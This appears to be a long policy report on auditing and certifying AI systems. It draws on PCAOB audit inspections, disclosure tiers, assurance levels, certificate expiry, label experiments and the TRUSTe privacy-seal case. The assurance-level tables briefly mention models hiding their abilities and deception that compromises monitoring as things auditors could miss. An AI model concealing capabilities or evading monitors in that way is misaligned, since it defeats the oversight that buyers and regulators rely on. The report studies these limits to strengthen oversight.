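The figures up to 2024 come from Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* (2025). *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) reports the 2025 rate, which is based on 64 audits at each firm, and much higher rates for the next two firms, BDO (34%) and Grant Thornton (33%). Across all the firms it inspected, the PCAOB found deficiencies in 46% of audits in 2023 and 39% in 2024 (*Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities*, 2025). Inspectors found faults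 in an even larger share of brokerage audits, 66% of those they examined in 2025 (Bloomberg Tax, *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says*, 2026).

The fall to 8% could mean that audits improved or that inspections got weaker. EY credits its drop from 28% to 5% to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. In *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026), the Center for Audit Quality, an industry group, also treats the lower rates as a sign of real progress.

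CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) questions the fall in the firms' deficiency rate from 20% to 8% in 2025. If the trend since 2022 had continued, the rate would have been about 17%, and the odds that chance alone explains the fall are about 1 in 14,000. In the meantime, the SEC had replaced most of the PCAOB's board and cut its budget. The four firms' reports are also dated up to nine weeks apart, whereas a year earlier all four had the same date. The gap might mean that some firms persuaded the board to remove findings, though the post concedes that this is speculation.

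In the longer series, 8% looks less strange, since the rate was only 12% in 2020 and Deloitte's was 4% that year. But the series also suggests that the rate may reflect how strict the inspectors are as well as how good the audits are. An AI overseer could tell these apart by having outside experts re-review a few old cases each year. If the experts kept finding problems that the inspectors had missed, a falling deficiency rate would not show that audits were improving.

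A high deficiency rate doesn't mean that most audit opinions are wrong. NACD, an association of American company directors, counted 1,451 deficient audits among the 4,668 that the PCAOB inspected, or about 31%. Yet it reports that inspections since 2009 have confirmed the largest firms' opinions 99% of the time. Inspectors mostly choose risky audits, so the deficiency rate for all audits is probably lower. An overseer that wants to estimate that rate should publish the results of its randomly selected inspections separately.

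### Did inspections improve audits?

In *The Impact of the PCAOB Individual Engagement Inspection Process*, Aobdia studied how auditors reacted to inspections of individual audits, using confidential PCAOB data for 2003 to 2013 that included the hours worked by audit teams at the largest firms (Kellogg Insight, *Audit Regulations Meant to Curb Accounting Scandals Are Working, Mostly*). After a Part I finding, auditors put more effort into the client's later audits, and the same partner or office also put more effort into audits that no one had inspected.

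After a clean inspection, auditors' effort fell and so did the quality of their clients' financial reports. The auditors may have learned that they were doing more than the PCAOB required. Some of the decline could also be a return to normal after an unusually careful year. Either way, an overseer shouldn't wait long to reinspect an auditor just because it passed once.

Auditors can also prepare for inspections they expect. *The Effect of Audit Firm Internal Inspections on Auditor Effort* found that audit firms' inspections of their own work are often predictable, and that teams concentrate their effort on the audits that inspectors end up choosing. The PCAOB's choices are partly predictable too. In *Deciphering the PCAOB Inspection Process*, Aobdia, Li and colleagues used public records of which company filings the PCAOB had looked up, and built a model that predicted its interest in Big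 Four audits fairly well from public information. Min Shen, one of the researchers, explains in George Mason University's *Peeking behind the PCAOB's curtain* (2025) that random picks make prediction harder, which is a good reason to keep the random part of Kalkar and colleagues' procedure even when complaints seem more urgent.

The evidence from other countries is weaker. *Establishment of National Public Audit Oversight Boards* (Vanstraelen, 2026) uses 20 years of data to compare how audit quality changed in countries with and without such a board. It found some evidence of improvement, but the result depended on how the researchers measured quality and designed the comparison. *Auditing the auditors*, Amsterdam Business School's summary of the study, adds that publishing inspection findings and enforcing the rules may account for part of the effect.

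*Insights into auditor public oversight boards* (Hanlon and Shroff, 2022) surveyed 170 inspectors in 20 countries, who similarly thought auditors improved their work to avoid public criticism and penalties. Inspectors have an obvious reason to believe inspections work, but the results of the cross-country study are consistent with their view.

### Inspecting AI audits without settled methods

The PCAOB judges audits against detailed standards, which AI auditors mostly lack. Inspectors can still check whether an auditor had enough evidence for its conclusion, which is the basis of a Part I.A finding. If an auditor gives a model 40 multiple-choice questions and concludes that it couldn't help anyone make a biological weapon, an inspector can tell that the evidence doesn't support the conclusion. But if the auditor watched novices use the model for two months, and another expert would have preferred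 four, the inspector has no agreed standard for calling the audit deficient.

Kalkar and colleagues propose several rules that would give inspectors more to check:

- The IVO records its plan before testing begins and justifies any later changes.
- Its report separates the results of planned tests from anything it found by exploring further.
- It discloses when no reliable method exists for a question.
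- Once researchers have shown that a method works, IVOs must use it to keep their official status.

These rules prevent an auditor from running ten tests and reporting only the three that went well, but they don't show that the planned tests were good. Kalkar and colleagues want separate research institutions to study the testing methods, much as "scientific foundation reviews" do for forensic techniques.

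Repeat testing is useful even without an agreed method. If two competent auditors reach different conclusions from the same evidence, the overseer may not know who is right, but it knows that readers shouldn't put much weight on either conclusion. PCAOB-style deficiency rates will be less useful at first, when each auditor has done only a few audits. If one of an auditor's five audits is deficient, its rate is 20%, and a second deficient audit among the five would double it.

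### Who gets to read the report

Published results let buyers compare companies and let researchers find mistakes, but a scheme can publish more or less of them:

| What the scheme publishes | Example | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because the report goes only to the auditee | California's AB 1405 | The company can be frank with the auditor | Buyers see only what the company chooses to show |
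| A summary | The public statement proposed by Kalkar and colleagues | It is short and easy to compare | Readers can't check the reasoning |
| The full report, with redactions | Illinois's audits of AI developers | Experts can examine the evidence that remains | Long reports, and disputes over what to remove |
| A register of results | The tracker proposed by Brundage and colleagues | Readers can see missing and outdated audits | One line per audit can hide important limits |

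AB 1405 requires a fairly informative report. It must include:

- the audit's scope and objectives;
- the results, with the documentation needed to show their basis;
- where appropriate, measures that would fix each deficiency;
- whether the company followed its own safety standards, where these are within the scope;
- the audit's limitations, including anything within the scope that the auditor didn't assess and important gaps in its access;
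- a signed and dated statement that the audit complied with the act.

The item on limitations would be especially useful to a buyer such as a hospital, which might learn that the auditor never saw how a diagnostic tool performs on children. But the act requires the auditor to give the report only to the auditee, and California's registry will list auditors, not results. The hospital has to ask the developer for the report, and the developer can refuse or send a flattering extract. A developer could also commission several audits and show customers only the most favorable one.

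A register could prevent this if auditors had to enter each audit when it began. Readers would then notice that two of the three had no published result. Brundage and colleagues propose a live tracker that would show each AI company's lead auditor, safety policies and recent audit conclusions, but they don't specify that it should include unfinished audits.

### Tiered disclosure and its limits

Kalkar and colleagues would give different readers different parts of the findings:

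| Reader | What it receives |
|---|---|
| The audited company and the oversight body | The full report and records, including confidential information |
| A regulator or court, when a problem needs correcting | The same, under the same security rules as the IVO |
| A body that settles a dispute about the audit | The parts relevant to the dispute |
| A company that uses another developer's model, or an insurer | Findings about that use, without the developer's secrets |
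| Standard-setters, researchers and policymakers | Anonymous patterns across many audits |
| The public | A statement of what the IVO assessed, the overall result and its limits |

Suppose an auditor finds that a tutoring app built on a frontier model gives children dangerous medical advice. The app's maker would learn which kinds of questions cause the problem, the model's developer would learn how its model contributes, and parents would learn that the app had failed. Neither the app's maker nor the parents would need to see the developer's training data.

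Brundage and colleagues suggest similar tiers. The board and senior executives would get the full report, and the company could publish a summary that the auditor confirms is fair. This confirmation would make it harder for the company to leave out the worst finding. But they would give regulators the full report only in some cases, whereas Kalkar and colleagues would always send it to the oversight body.

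Developers have good reasons to keep some material private. A report that explained exactly how to get past a model's safeguards would help criminals, and details of training methods would help competitors. Brundage and colleagues add that test questions about biological weapons, and their answers, can themselves be dangerous. Developers could also train their models on published test questions, which would inflate later results.

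Developers can use the same reasons to hide embarrassing findings. Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge that no one has established how much protection is right. Companies will refuse access without enough protection, but too much lets them suppress results. The redaction rights in embedded assessors' contracts don't cover the conclusions, but developers can still use them to remove much of the evidence.

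A scheme can reduce the conflict between disclosure and security by publishing a finding without the instructions for exploiting it. For example, it can report that a safeguard failed in 30 of 100 attempts without describing the attempts. It could also adapt the PCAOB's 12-month rule by giving a developer a fixed time to repair a weakness before the overseer publishes the details. Twelve months would often be too long for AI, because customers would keep using the faulty system. If the company and the auditor disagree about a redaction, an arbitrator or the overseer should decide.

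### How much confidence an audit can support

A published result is also easy to misread if it doesn't state how much access the auditor had. Brundage and colleagues want every report to state which of their four AI Assurance Levels it reached:

| Level | Time and access | Rough cost | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months; tests of several versions from the outside, and a few internal documents | $300,000–$600,000 | Hidden abilities, practices that differ from the documents, and any deliberate concealment |
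| 2. Moderate | Months; partial access to models' internals, company records and staff interviews | $1 million or more | Problems in systems the auditor didn't sample, and skilful fraud |
| 3. High | Several years; full access to all models and authority to examine anything | Several million dollars a year | Deception that compromises the monitoring or the hardware |
| 4. Very high | Continuous; several audit teams, surprise inspections and checks on the hardware | Several million dollars a year | Tricks that no one has thought of |

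The cost estimates date from January 2026 and are very uncertain. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They expected level 2 to become feasible by mid-2026. METR's work inside Anthropic that autumn had some features of level 2, such as interviews and internal data, but METR wasn't auditing the company against agreed criteria.

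Suppose a report finds "no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks". Its meaning depends on the level:

| What a reader might ask | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| How hard did the auditor try? | It ran its own tests and a limited number of attacks | It made extensive, targeted attacks and could remove all the safeguards |
| Could the model have hidden its abilities? | Yes, the auditor could easily have missed this | Less likely, because the auditor looked for signs of it inside the model |
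| Do customers use the model that the auditor tested? | The company says so | The auditor checked |
| Did the company run its own tests as described? | The company says so | The auditor repeated a sample |
| Could the company have a more dangerous model elsewhere? | Yes | Yes, if the auditor didn't sample it |

A bank that wants to give its programmers the model can conclude from a level 1 audit that a competent outsider found no obvious danger in one version over a few weeks, but not that the model would be no help to a skilled hacker. From a level 2 audit, it can conclude that auditors made a serious attempt to bring out dangerous abilities in the model its staff will use, and failed. An insurer covering everything the developer does would need more than a level 2 audit, which still relies on the assumption that the unsampled parts of the company resemble the sampled ones.

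### When a result should expire

Leading AI companies release a new model about every two months on average, according to Kalkar and colleagues. An audit that takes three months may therefore describe a model that the developer has already replaced. Fully auditing every new version would be expensive and probably impossible with so few auditors.

Some findings last longer than others, so a report can give each one its own expiry rule. Brundage and colleagues suggest matching the timing of checks to how quickly things change:

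- **Company procedures**, such as who approves a release, change slowly. A yearly or half-yearly check is usually enough.
- **A model's abilities** can change with any further training. A new release should trigger a review.
- **Safeguards and settings** can change at any time, so automated monitoring should alert the auditor when they differ from what it tested.

Each certificate would list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings, and the changes that would require a new check. After such a change, the certificate would be downgraded or marked as under review. Similarly, an aviation organisation must apply to amend its approval if it changes so that it no longer meets the requirements.

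Deciding which changes matter is the difficult part, and Brundage and colleagues note that there is no consensus on this for AI. For a hiring tool, the auditor could rerun its original bias test after every update. If each group's selection rate stayed within, say, two percentage points of the first result, the certificate would remain valid. If not, it would be suspended until the auditor had investigated. A short test like this is harder to design for a frontier model, which may gain an ability that no one thought to test for in the original audit.

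Neither the developer nor the auditor should decide alone whether a change is serious, because the developer saves money by calling it minor and the auditor earns another fee by calling it major. The overseer could set the criteria and require developers to report all changes, including those they consider trivial.

A result can also become outdated when the system stays the same. If researchers discover a new way around safeguards in March, an audit from January may no longer support its conclusion. Kalkar and colleagues therefore want IVOs to retire methods that are found to miss important behaviour. A fixed end date limits how long a result can remain valid after a change that no one reports. The public register should show when a result has expired, because the developer may leave the old certificate on its website.

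## What certification does to trust and adoption

Certification can increase people's trust in certified AI systems, help them judge which systems deserve trust, and lead more organisations to use AI or seek audits. These effects are easy to confuse, but only the second is evidence that certificates inform people.

| Effect | What would show it | Could a worthless certificate cause it? |
|---|---|---|
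| People trust certified systems more | Higher ratings or sales with a label than without | Yes |
| People trust the right systems more | Buyers with access to labels choose sound systems more often | No |
| More organisations use AI or seek audits | More deployments or more certificates | Yes, until buyers discover the problem |

### Experiments with labels

Most experiments test only the first effect, and their results conflict. *Beyond Black Boxes* (2026) reports three studies in which a simple certification label increased people's trust in an AI system and their intention to use it. Labels that also displayed principles of trustworthy AI worked even better. After seeing labelled systems, people trusted unlabelled ones less. That could hurt a developer that has a sound product but can't afford an audit.

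*Formal verification for robo-advisors* (Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues, 2025) used a larger sample but did not find a clearer effect. Its 520 participants in Germany were asked to imagine that they had inherited €100,000 and could let an online bank's adviser invest some of it. Each was offered one of four advisers. The certificate used in the study came from TÜV, a German inspection company best known for checking cars.

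| Adviser | Trust (1 to 5) | Sense of understanding the adviser (1 to 5) | Average investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software with no quality information | 3.16 | 2.95 | €51,673 |
| Certified software | 3.06 | 3.16 | €54,454 |
| Software with a mathematical proof that it works correctly | 3.04 | 3.30 | €56,020 |
| Certified human | 3.27 | 3.25 | €59,696 |

The differences in trust and investment between the three kinds of software were small enough to be due to chance. People with the certified software invested about €2,800 (0.09 standard deviations) more than those with no information. The proof did make people feel they understood the software better, although hardly anyone outside mathematics could check such a proof.

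The wording may explain part of this result. Tausch and colleagues told participants that the certificate covered standards and processes but didn't ensure that the software worked correctly, which gave them good reason not to invest more. A bank's real customers would probably see only a badge. Participants' ratings changed much more when they learned whether the investment had made or lost money.

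Tausch and colleagues also discuss a possible reason labels work in some studies but not in others. A label may raise trust only up to a certain point, so it does little for a system that people already trust. If so, an unknown developer gains more from a certificate than a well-known one, regardless of product quality.

The wording of a label can also affect how people see a technology. Dorsch and Deroy (2024), in *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"*, gave 478 people guidelines for either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI in cars. The word "trustworthy" didn't significantly change their judgements of three driving scenarios, but it made the technology seem easier to use and more benevolent. Seeing a car as benevolent doesn't help a buyer judge its brakes, and a certificate that names the property the auditor tested is less likely to create that impression.

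People's stated views of a system can also change more than their behavior. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested warnings, not certificates, on 2,610 people who used an AI that flattered them. A label disclosing the flattery reduced moral trust in the AI by 0.18 standard deviations and trust in its performance by 0.11, but had little effect on how far people followed its advice. A certificate could similarly raise reported trust without changing behavior much, so a certifier that measures its success with trust surveys could overestimate its influence on what people do.

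The reputation of a label's issuer probably matters too. In interviews for *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), the two biggest sources of trust were responsible authorities and personal experience with AI systems. But a respected authority can still issue a label based on a weak test.

To test whether labels help people choose sound systems, researchers would have to give people a mix of sound and faulty systems, label some accurately, and count how often people picked a sound one. If the labels raised trust in both kinds equally, people would trust the systems more but be no better at telling which were sound.

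### What polls about IVOs measure

Polls on independent verification organizations (IVOs) are less direct evidence of the second effect, because they measure opinions of an idea and not of particular systems. Fathom's *Independent Verification Organizations (IVOs)* reports that 67% of Americans had a positive impression of the idea and 17% had a negative one. Fathom campaigns for IVOs and sponsored the poll, though it takes no money from corporations. It defines an IVO as "independent" and "expert-led". If respondents heard a similar description, they were in effect being asked whether they liked independent experts, and most people do. Kalkar and colleagues add that 56% of respondents to Fathom's research would entrust AI guardrails to independent experts.

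In September 2026, a Quinnipiac University poll found even broader support for independent safety standards than the polling Fathom sponsored. Quinnipiac has no IVO scheme to promote, so Fathom's sponsorship is less likely to explain the public's enthusiasm. Legislators can conclude from these polls that voters would welcome a scheme, but not that it would catch a dangerous system.

Smith, McKenzie and Jones asked more specific questions for their *IVO Study Report* (2026), which Virginia State University's Center for Responsible AI prepared for a state technology commission. According to Kalkar and colleagues, respondents considered IVOs useful mainly where harm could be severe or hard to reverse, or where existing oversight was too weak. They rated a combination of IVOs and other mechanisms at least as highly as IVOs alone for catching real harms. The university's *Center for Responsible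 AI (CRAI)* lists Gabriella Waters, one of Kalkar's co-authors, as its first director, so the two works are not fully independent. The survey also records only opinions about what would catch harms.

### When certified websites were worse

Better evidence comes from website privacy seals. In the early 2000s, many websites displayed a seal from TRUSTe, a company that certified them for a fee. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, checked whether sites with the seal deserved more trust.

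He used data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software visited websites and tested them. It entered a different email address into each form to see which sites led to junk mail, and installed programs on isolated virtual computers to look for spyware. Edelman then compared the results for about half a million popular sites with the certifiers' membership lists:

| Group | Sites | Untrustworthy | Share |
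|---|---|---|---|
| Certified by TRUSTe | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Not certified by TRUSTe | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| Certified by BBBOnLine, a stricter competitor | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |

A visitor who relied on TRUSTe's seal was more than twice as likely to land on an untrustworthy site. The pattern held when Edelman accounted for a site's popularity and type, and when he looked only at sites with forms or downloads. BBBOnLine's better result is less certain, because three bad sites are too few to rule out chance.

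TRUSTe (2006) rejected an early version of the finding, replying that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to make changes first. It also had a fair point that its privacy seal didn't limit how many emails a site sent or what software it offered. A site could therefore follow TRUSTe's rules and still fail SiteAdvisor's tests. Edelman, who sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, argued that users took the seal as a sign of generally good business practices. If he was right, the seal misled users even when TRUSTe applied its rules correctly.

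#### How a certifier can reject bad applicants and still mislead

A certificate is good news about a system only if sound systems are more likely to hold it than bad ones. Edelman derives this from Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a belief:

P(certified | sound) > P(certified | bad)

The result depends on both who applies and how strict the certifier is. Suppose there are 1,000 hiring tools, 900 sound and 100 biased. Developers of 450 sound tools and 90 biased ones apply. The other sound tools' developers don't, because they have well-known brands and don't need a certificate. The certifier passes all the sound applicants and rejects 20 of the biased ones.

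That leaves 520 certified tools, of which 70 (13.5%) are biased, and 480 uncertified tools, of which 30 (6.3%) are biased. Every rejection was correct, but an employer would still be less likely to get a biased tool by choosing an uncertified one. The certifier would have to reject more than 40 of the 90 biased applicants for certification to indicate a lower risk of bias.

TRUSTe's 12% rejection rate doesn't settle the argument, because it doesn't show which applicants were rejected. In this example, rejecting 12% would be plenty if those applicants had the biased tools, but useless if they were developers with untidy paperwork.

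#### Why buyers didn't stop trusting the seal

Edelman suggests that a worthless seal can survive if some users are slow to learn to ignore it or never do. TRUSTe started with reputable members, and companies such as Microsoft and eBay displayed its seal. Less reputable sites could then profit from the trust that the early members had built.

TRUSTe's old membership lists fit this explanation. None of its 28 members in January 1998 were untrustworthy by Edelman's measure, compared with 2.2% of 319 a year later and 3.4% of 1,554 in January 2006. He had to judge all the sites by their recent behaviour, so some that he counted as untrustworthy may have been honest when they joined.

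Weak enforcement did not reverse the trend. TRUSTe revoked only two certificates in its first ten years. From January 2003 it received 3,416 complaints and concluded that none required a member to change anything. In 2004 it cleared Gratis Internet, a company that New York's Attorney General later found had sold the personal details of 7.2 million users despite promising not to.

BBBOnLine examined applicants in more detail than TRUSTe and required them to have a satisfactory record of handling complaints. But it had fewer members, so judging the two schemes by membership would have favoured TRUSTe. BBBOnLine had issued only 631 privacy certificates, faced a backlog, and eventually closed the programme to new applicants.

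### Could this happen with AI certificates?

Several conditions would make the same problem likely in AI:

- Buyers can't tell a sound system from a poor one before they use it, and often can't tell afterwards.
- A poor system can pass at little extra cost, for example because the auditor relies on the developer's own statements.
- Developers of poor systems gain more from a certificate than developers of good ones.
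- The certifier earns money from each certificate and loses little when it makes a mistake.

Job applicants rarely discover that a hiring tool treated them unfairly, so the first condition will often hold. The second depends on the scheme, because a poor product can more easily obtain a certificate for AI management than one that requires the tool to pass repeated tests. AI certifiers could also repeat TRUSTe's history if well-known developers get certified first and weaker ones follow.

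The third condition is less certain. An honest start-up with no reputation also has a lot to gain from a certificate, and passing a demanding test would cost it less than a competitor that first had to repair a faulty product. If enough honest start-ups apply, certified systems could be better than average even if the certifier is fairly lenient.

Mandatory audits keep weak developers from being the only applicants, but they can still look for lenient auditors. Edelman suggests making certifiers liable when they negligently approve untrustworthy sites, and publishing complaints about certified companies. Liability would be the stronger remedy, but it could also drive careful certifiers out of a market that has few of them.

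### Why companies seek certificates

Companies usually seek certificates because customers or governments want them. *Global Competition, Institutions, and the Diffusion of Organizational Practices* (Guler, Guillén and Macpherson, 2002) examines the spread of ISO 9000, a family of quality management standards, in 85 countries. Governments and multinational companies were important in spreading it, partly because they could press suppliers to get certified. *The Strategic Use of Decentralized Institutions* (King, Lenox and Terlaak, 2005) found that factories were more likely to certify their environmental management when their buyers were far away or abroad, which makes it harder for buyers to inspect the factories themselves.

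AI developers often sell to customers who can't inspect the product, so similar pressure could spread ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems. Its early adopters included large suppliers to businesses. Amazon Web Services announced certification for several AI services in November 2024, and Anthropic announced its own in January 2025. The 19 certifiers seeking UKAS accreditation in autumn 2025 evidently expected more customers. These signs of interest don't measure uptake. Even a full count of certificates would be hard to interpret, since a certificate may cover a single product line or an entire company.

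TRUSTe's customers show that renewals don't prove quality. Edelman points out that a website can show its seal to some visitors, hide it from others, and compare sales. Hundreds of companies renewed their certificates year after year, which suggests that the seal paid for itself. Customers' trust was worth the same to these companies whether or not they deserved it.

#### What older standards did to performance

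Research on older management standards is more encouraging, though it doesn't all point the same way.

*Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) compared Californian companies that adopted ISO 9001, the main quality standard, with similar companies that didn't. The adopters were more likely to survive, and their sales and employment grew faster. Injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of injuries didn't. Well-run companies may be more likely to adopt the standard, and comparing similar companies only partly corrects for this.

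*Covenants with Weak Swords* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) found that American facilities certified to ISO 14001, the environmental standard, reduced their pollution more than uncertified ones. *Decoupling of Standard Implementation from Certification* (Aravind and Christmann, 2011) found that facilities that followed the standard closely did better than those that treated it as a formality, although both could hold the same certificate.

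*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) studied Responsible Care, a set of environmental and safety principles that the American chemical industry adopted after the Bhopal disaster. Members didn't need outside certification at the time. Dirtier companies were more likely to take part, and members improved more slowly than non-members.

Outside audits can therefore affect a company's performance, but these studies measured pollution, and fairness or loss of control often can't be measured the same way. An AI management certificate could have a smaller effect because it is hard to tell whether the procedures work.

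### Cost and other barriers

Certificates are harder for small developers to afford, even if everyone pays the same price. Suppose certification costs $40,000 a year in fees and staff time, and a developer makes $5,000 on each customer. The developer needs eight extra customers to cover the cost. A start-up with 20 customers would have to grow by 40%, and a large company with 2,000 by 0.4%. If customers start to distrust unlabelled products, as in *Beyond Black Boxes*, the start-up may also lose sales if it isn't certified.

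A scheme can charge small companies less or split the cost of standard tests among them. It shouldn't make the audit easier for them, because a buyer would then have to know which version each company had passed.

Companies that might commission an audit also worry about what they would have to reveal. DSIT found that they may withhold information because it is commercially sensitive, because they want to sell the product without delay, or because they don't realise how risky their systems are. When they don't know what an auditor needs, they may also fear that sharing too much will make their systems less secure. A standard list of required documents would help with this fear at little cost.

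*Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners, 73% of whom thought companies with better responsible-AI practices were more likely to succeed financially. Only 27% felt they had the in-house expertise to judge such practices, and 14% (about eight people) rated their ability to assess the risks as good. The sample is small, but investors who can't judge a company's safety work themselves are likely to use a certificate and may struggle to notice a bad one.

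### The case that certification speeds adoption

Papakonstantinou and colleagues argue that buyers who can't distinguish good AI from bad discount every developer's claims. For example, a hospital might pay $100,000 for a sound diagnostic tool and $20,000 for a poor one. If it thinks half the tools on sale are sound and can't tell which, it will offer about $60,000. A developer that spends $80,000 to make a sound tool can't accept that, so it leaves the market or cuts corners. A reliable certificate would let the developer charge enough to continue, and the hospital would get a tool it otherwise couldn't find.

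Certification could also save work. Without it, 50 hospitals might each test the same tool, and those without the staff to test it might not buy any AI. DSIT expects greater confidence to increase adoption for similar reasons. It created an £11 million fund for new assurance methods and is considering using some of the money to test them alongside AI in its regional adoption programme. It could find out whether assurance itself makes a difference by comparing businesses that received both the AI and the assurance with similar ones that received only the AI.

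Papakonstantinou and colleagues mention industry surveys suggesting that companies investing in responsible AI can adopt AI faster. This is weak evidence about the effects of certification, because rich, well-organised companies may find it easier to do both, and responsible practices inside a company aren't the same as an outside audit.

The argument in the Digital Trust Council's paper also depends on certificates that can identify good systems. The paper acknowledges that today's established evaluation methods can't measure everything trustworthiness requires, and it proposes certificates based on verified outcomes, including benefits. These would be slower and more expensive to earn than certificates based on documents.

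### The case that it gives false comfort

Buyers often read more into a certificate than it covers. Tausch and colleagues describe research from 1999 on WebTrust, a seal that accountants awarded to online shops for their business and security practices. Shoppers who saw the seal expected better products. Buyers can make the same mistake with ISO/IEC 42001 certificates.

When a certified product then fails, the disappointment can also damage trust in other certificates, including those from careful certifiers.

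Even an accurate certificate can do harm if buyers stop checking for themselves. In a hypothetical case, 10% of uncertified diagnostic tools are faulty and a hospital's own tests catch 60% of those, so it ends up using a faulty tool 4% of the time. Certification halves the share of faulty tools to 5%, but the hospital now skips its tests and uses a faulty tool 5% of the time. If it had kept testing, the figure would have been 2%. Many small clinics do no tests at all, however, so even a modest certificate would make them safer.

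The same certificate may protect a clinic that used to buy AI systems without evaluating them and lead a large hospital to weaken its own checks. Higher adoption doesn't by itself show that a scheme works, because unwarranted trust also increases sales. A scheme should reduce both excessive distrust of good systems and excessive trust in bad ones.

### Measures that would tell them apart

A scheme could collect several kinds of evidence from the start:

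| Measure | Sign that certificates inform | Sign of false comfort |
|---|---|---|
| Surprise tests of certified and uncertified systems | Certified systems fail less often | Failure rates are similar, or certified systems do worse |
| Serious incidents for a given amount of use | Fewer with certified systems | Just as many or more |
| Quality of each year's new certificate holders | Steady or improving | Newer holders do worse than older ones |
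| Complaints and revocations | The certifier upholds some complaints and withdraws some certificates | Many complaints and no consequences |
| Buyers' answers about what a certificate covers | Most know what the auditor didn't check | Many think it guarantees a safe product |
| Buyers' own checks | They continue, or shift to what the audit left out | They stop |

The surprise tests are the most useful measure because they come closest to what Edelman did with websites. For hiring tools, an overseer could buy access like an ordinary customer and submit the same invented applications to certified and uncertified products. The overseer would need a right to do this, since a developer's terms of use may forbid it.

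Certified tools can look more or less safe than uncertified ones depending on whether incidents are counted per tool or per decision. Suppose 100 certified tools cause 30 incidents in a year and 900 uncertified tools cause 90. The certified tools have three times as many incidents per tool. But if they made ten million decisions and the uncertified tools made nine million, they caused three incidents per million decisions, compared with ten for the uncertified tools. Certified developers may also have to disclose incidents that others can leave unreported, which would make certification look worse than it is.

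A lower incident rate among certified systems doesn't show that audits made them safer, because careful developers may be more likely to apply. If more companies apply than the auditors can handle, the scheme could draw lots to decide who goes first. Comparing the two groups while the second waits would show what the audits changed. The scheme could also study buyers by showing certificates to a random half of an online marketplace's customers and recording whether they choose better tools than the rest.

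Frontier AI has too few developers for any of these failure rates to be reliable, and the worst incidents may be of kinds that have not happened before. An overseer would learn more by having a second team repeat each audit and recording how often it found serious problems the first had missed.
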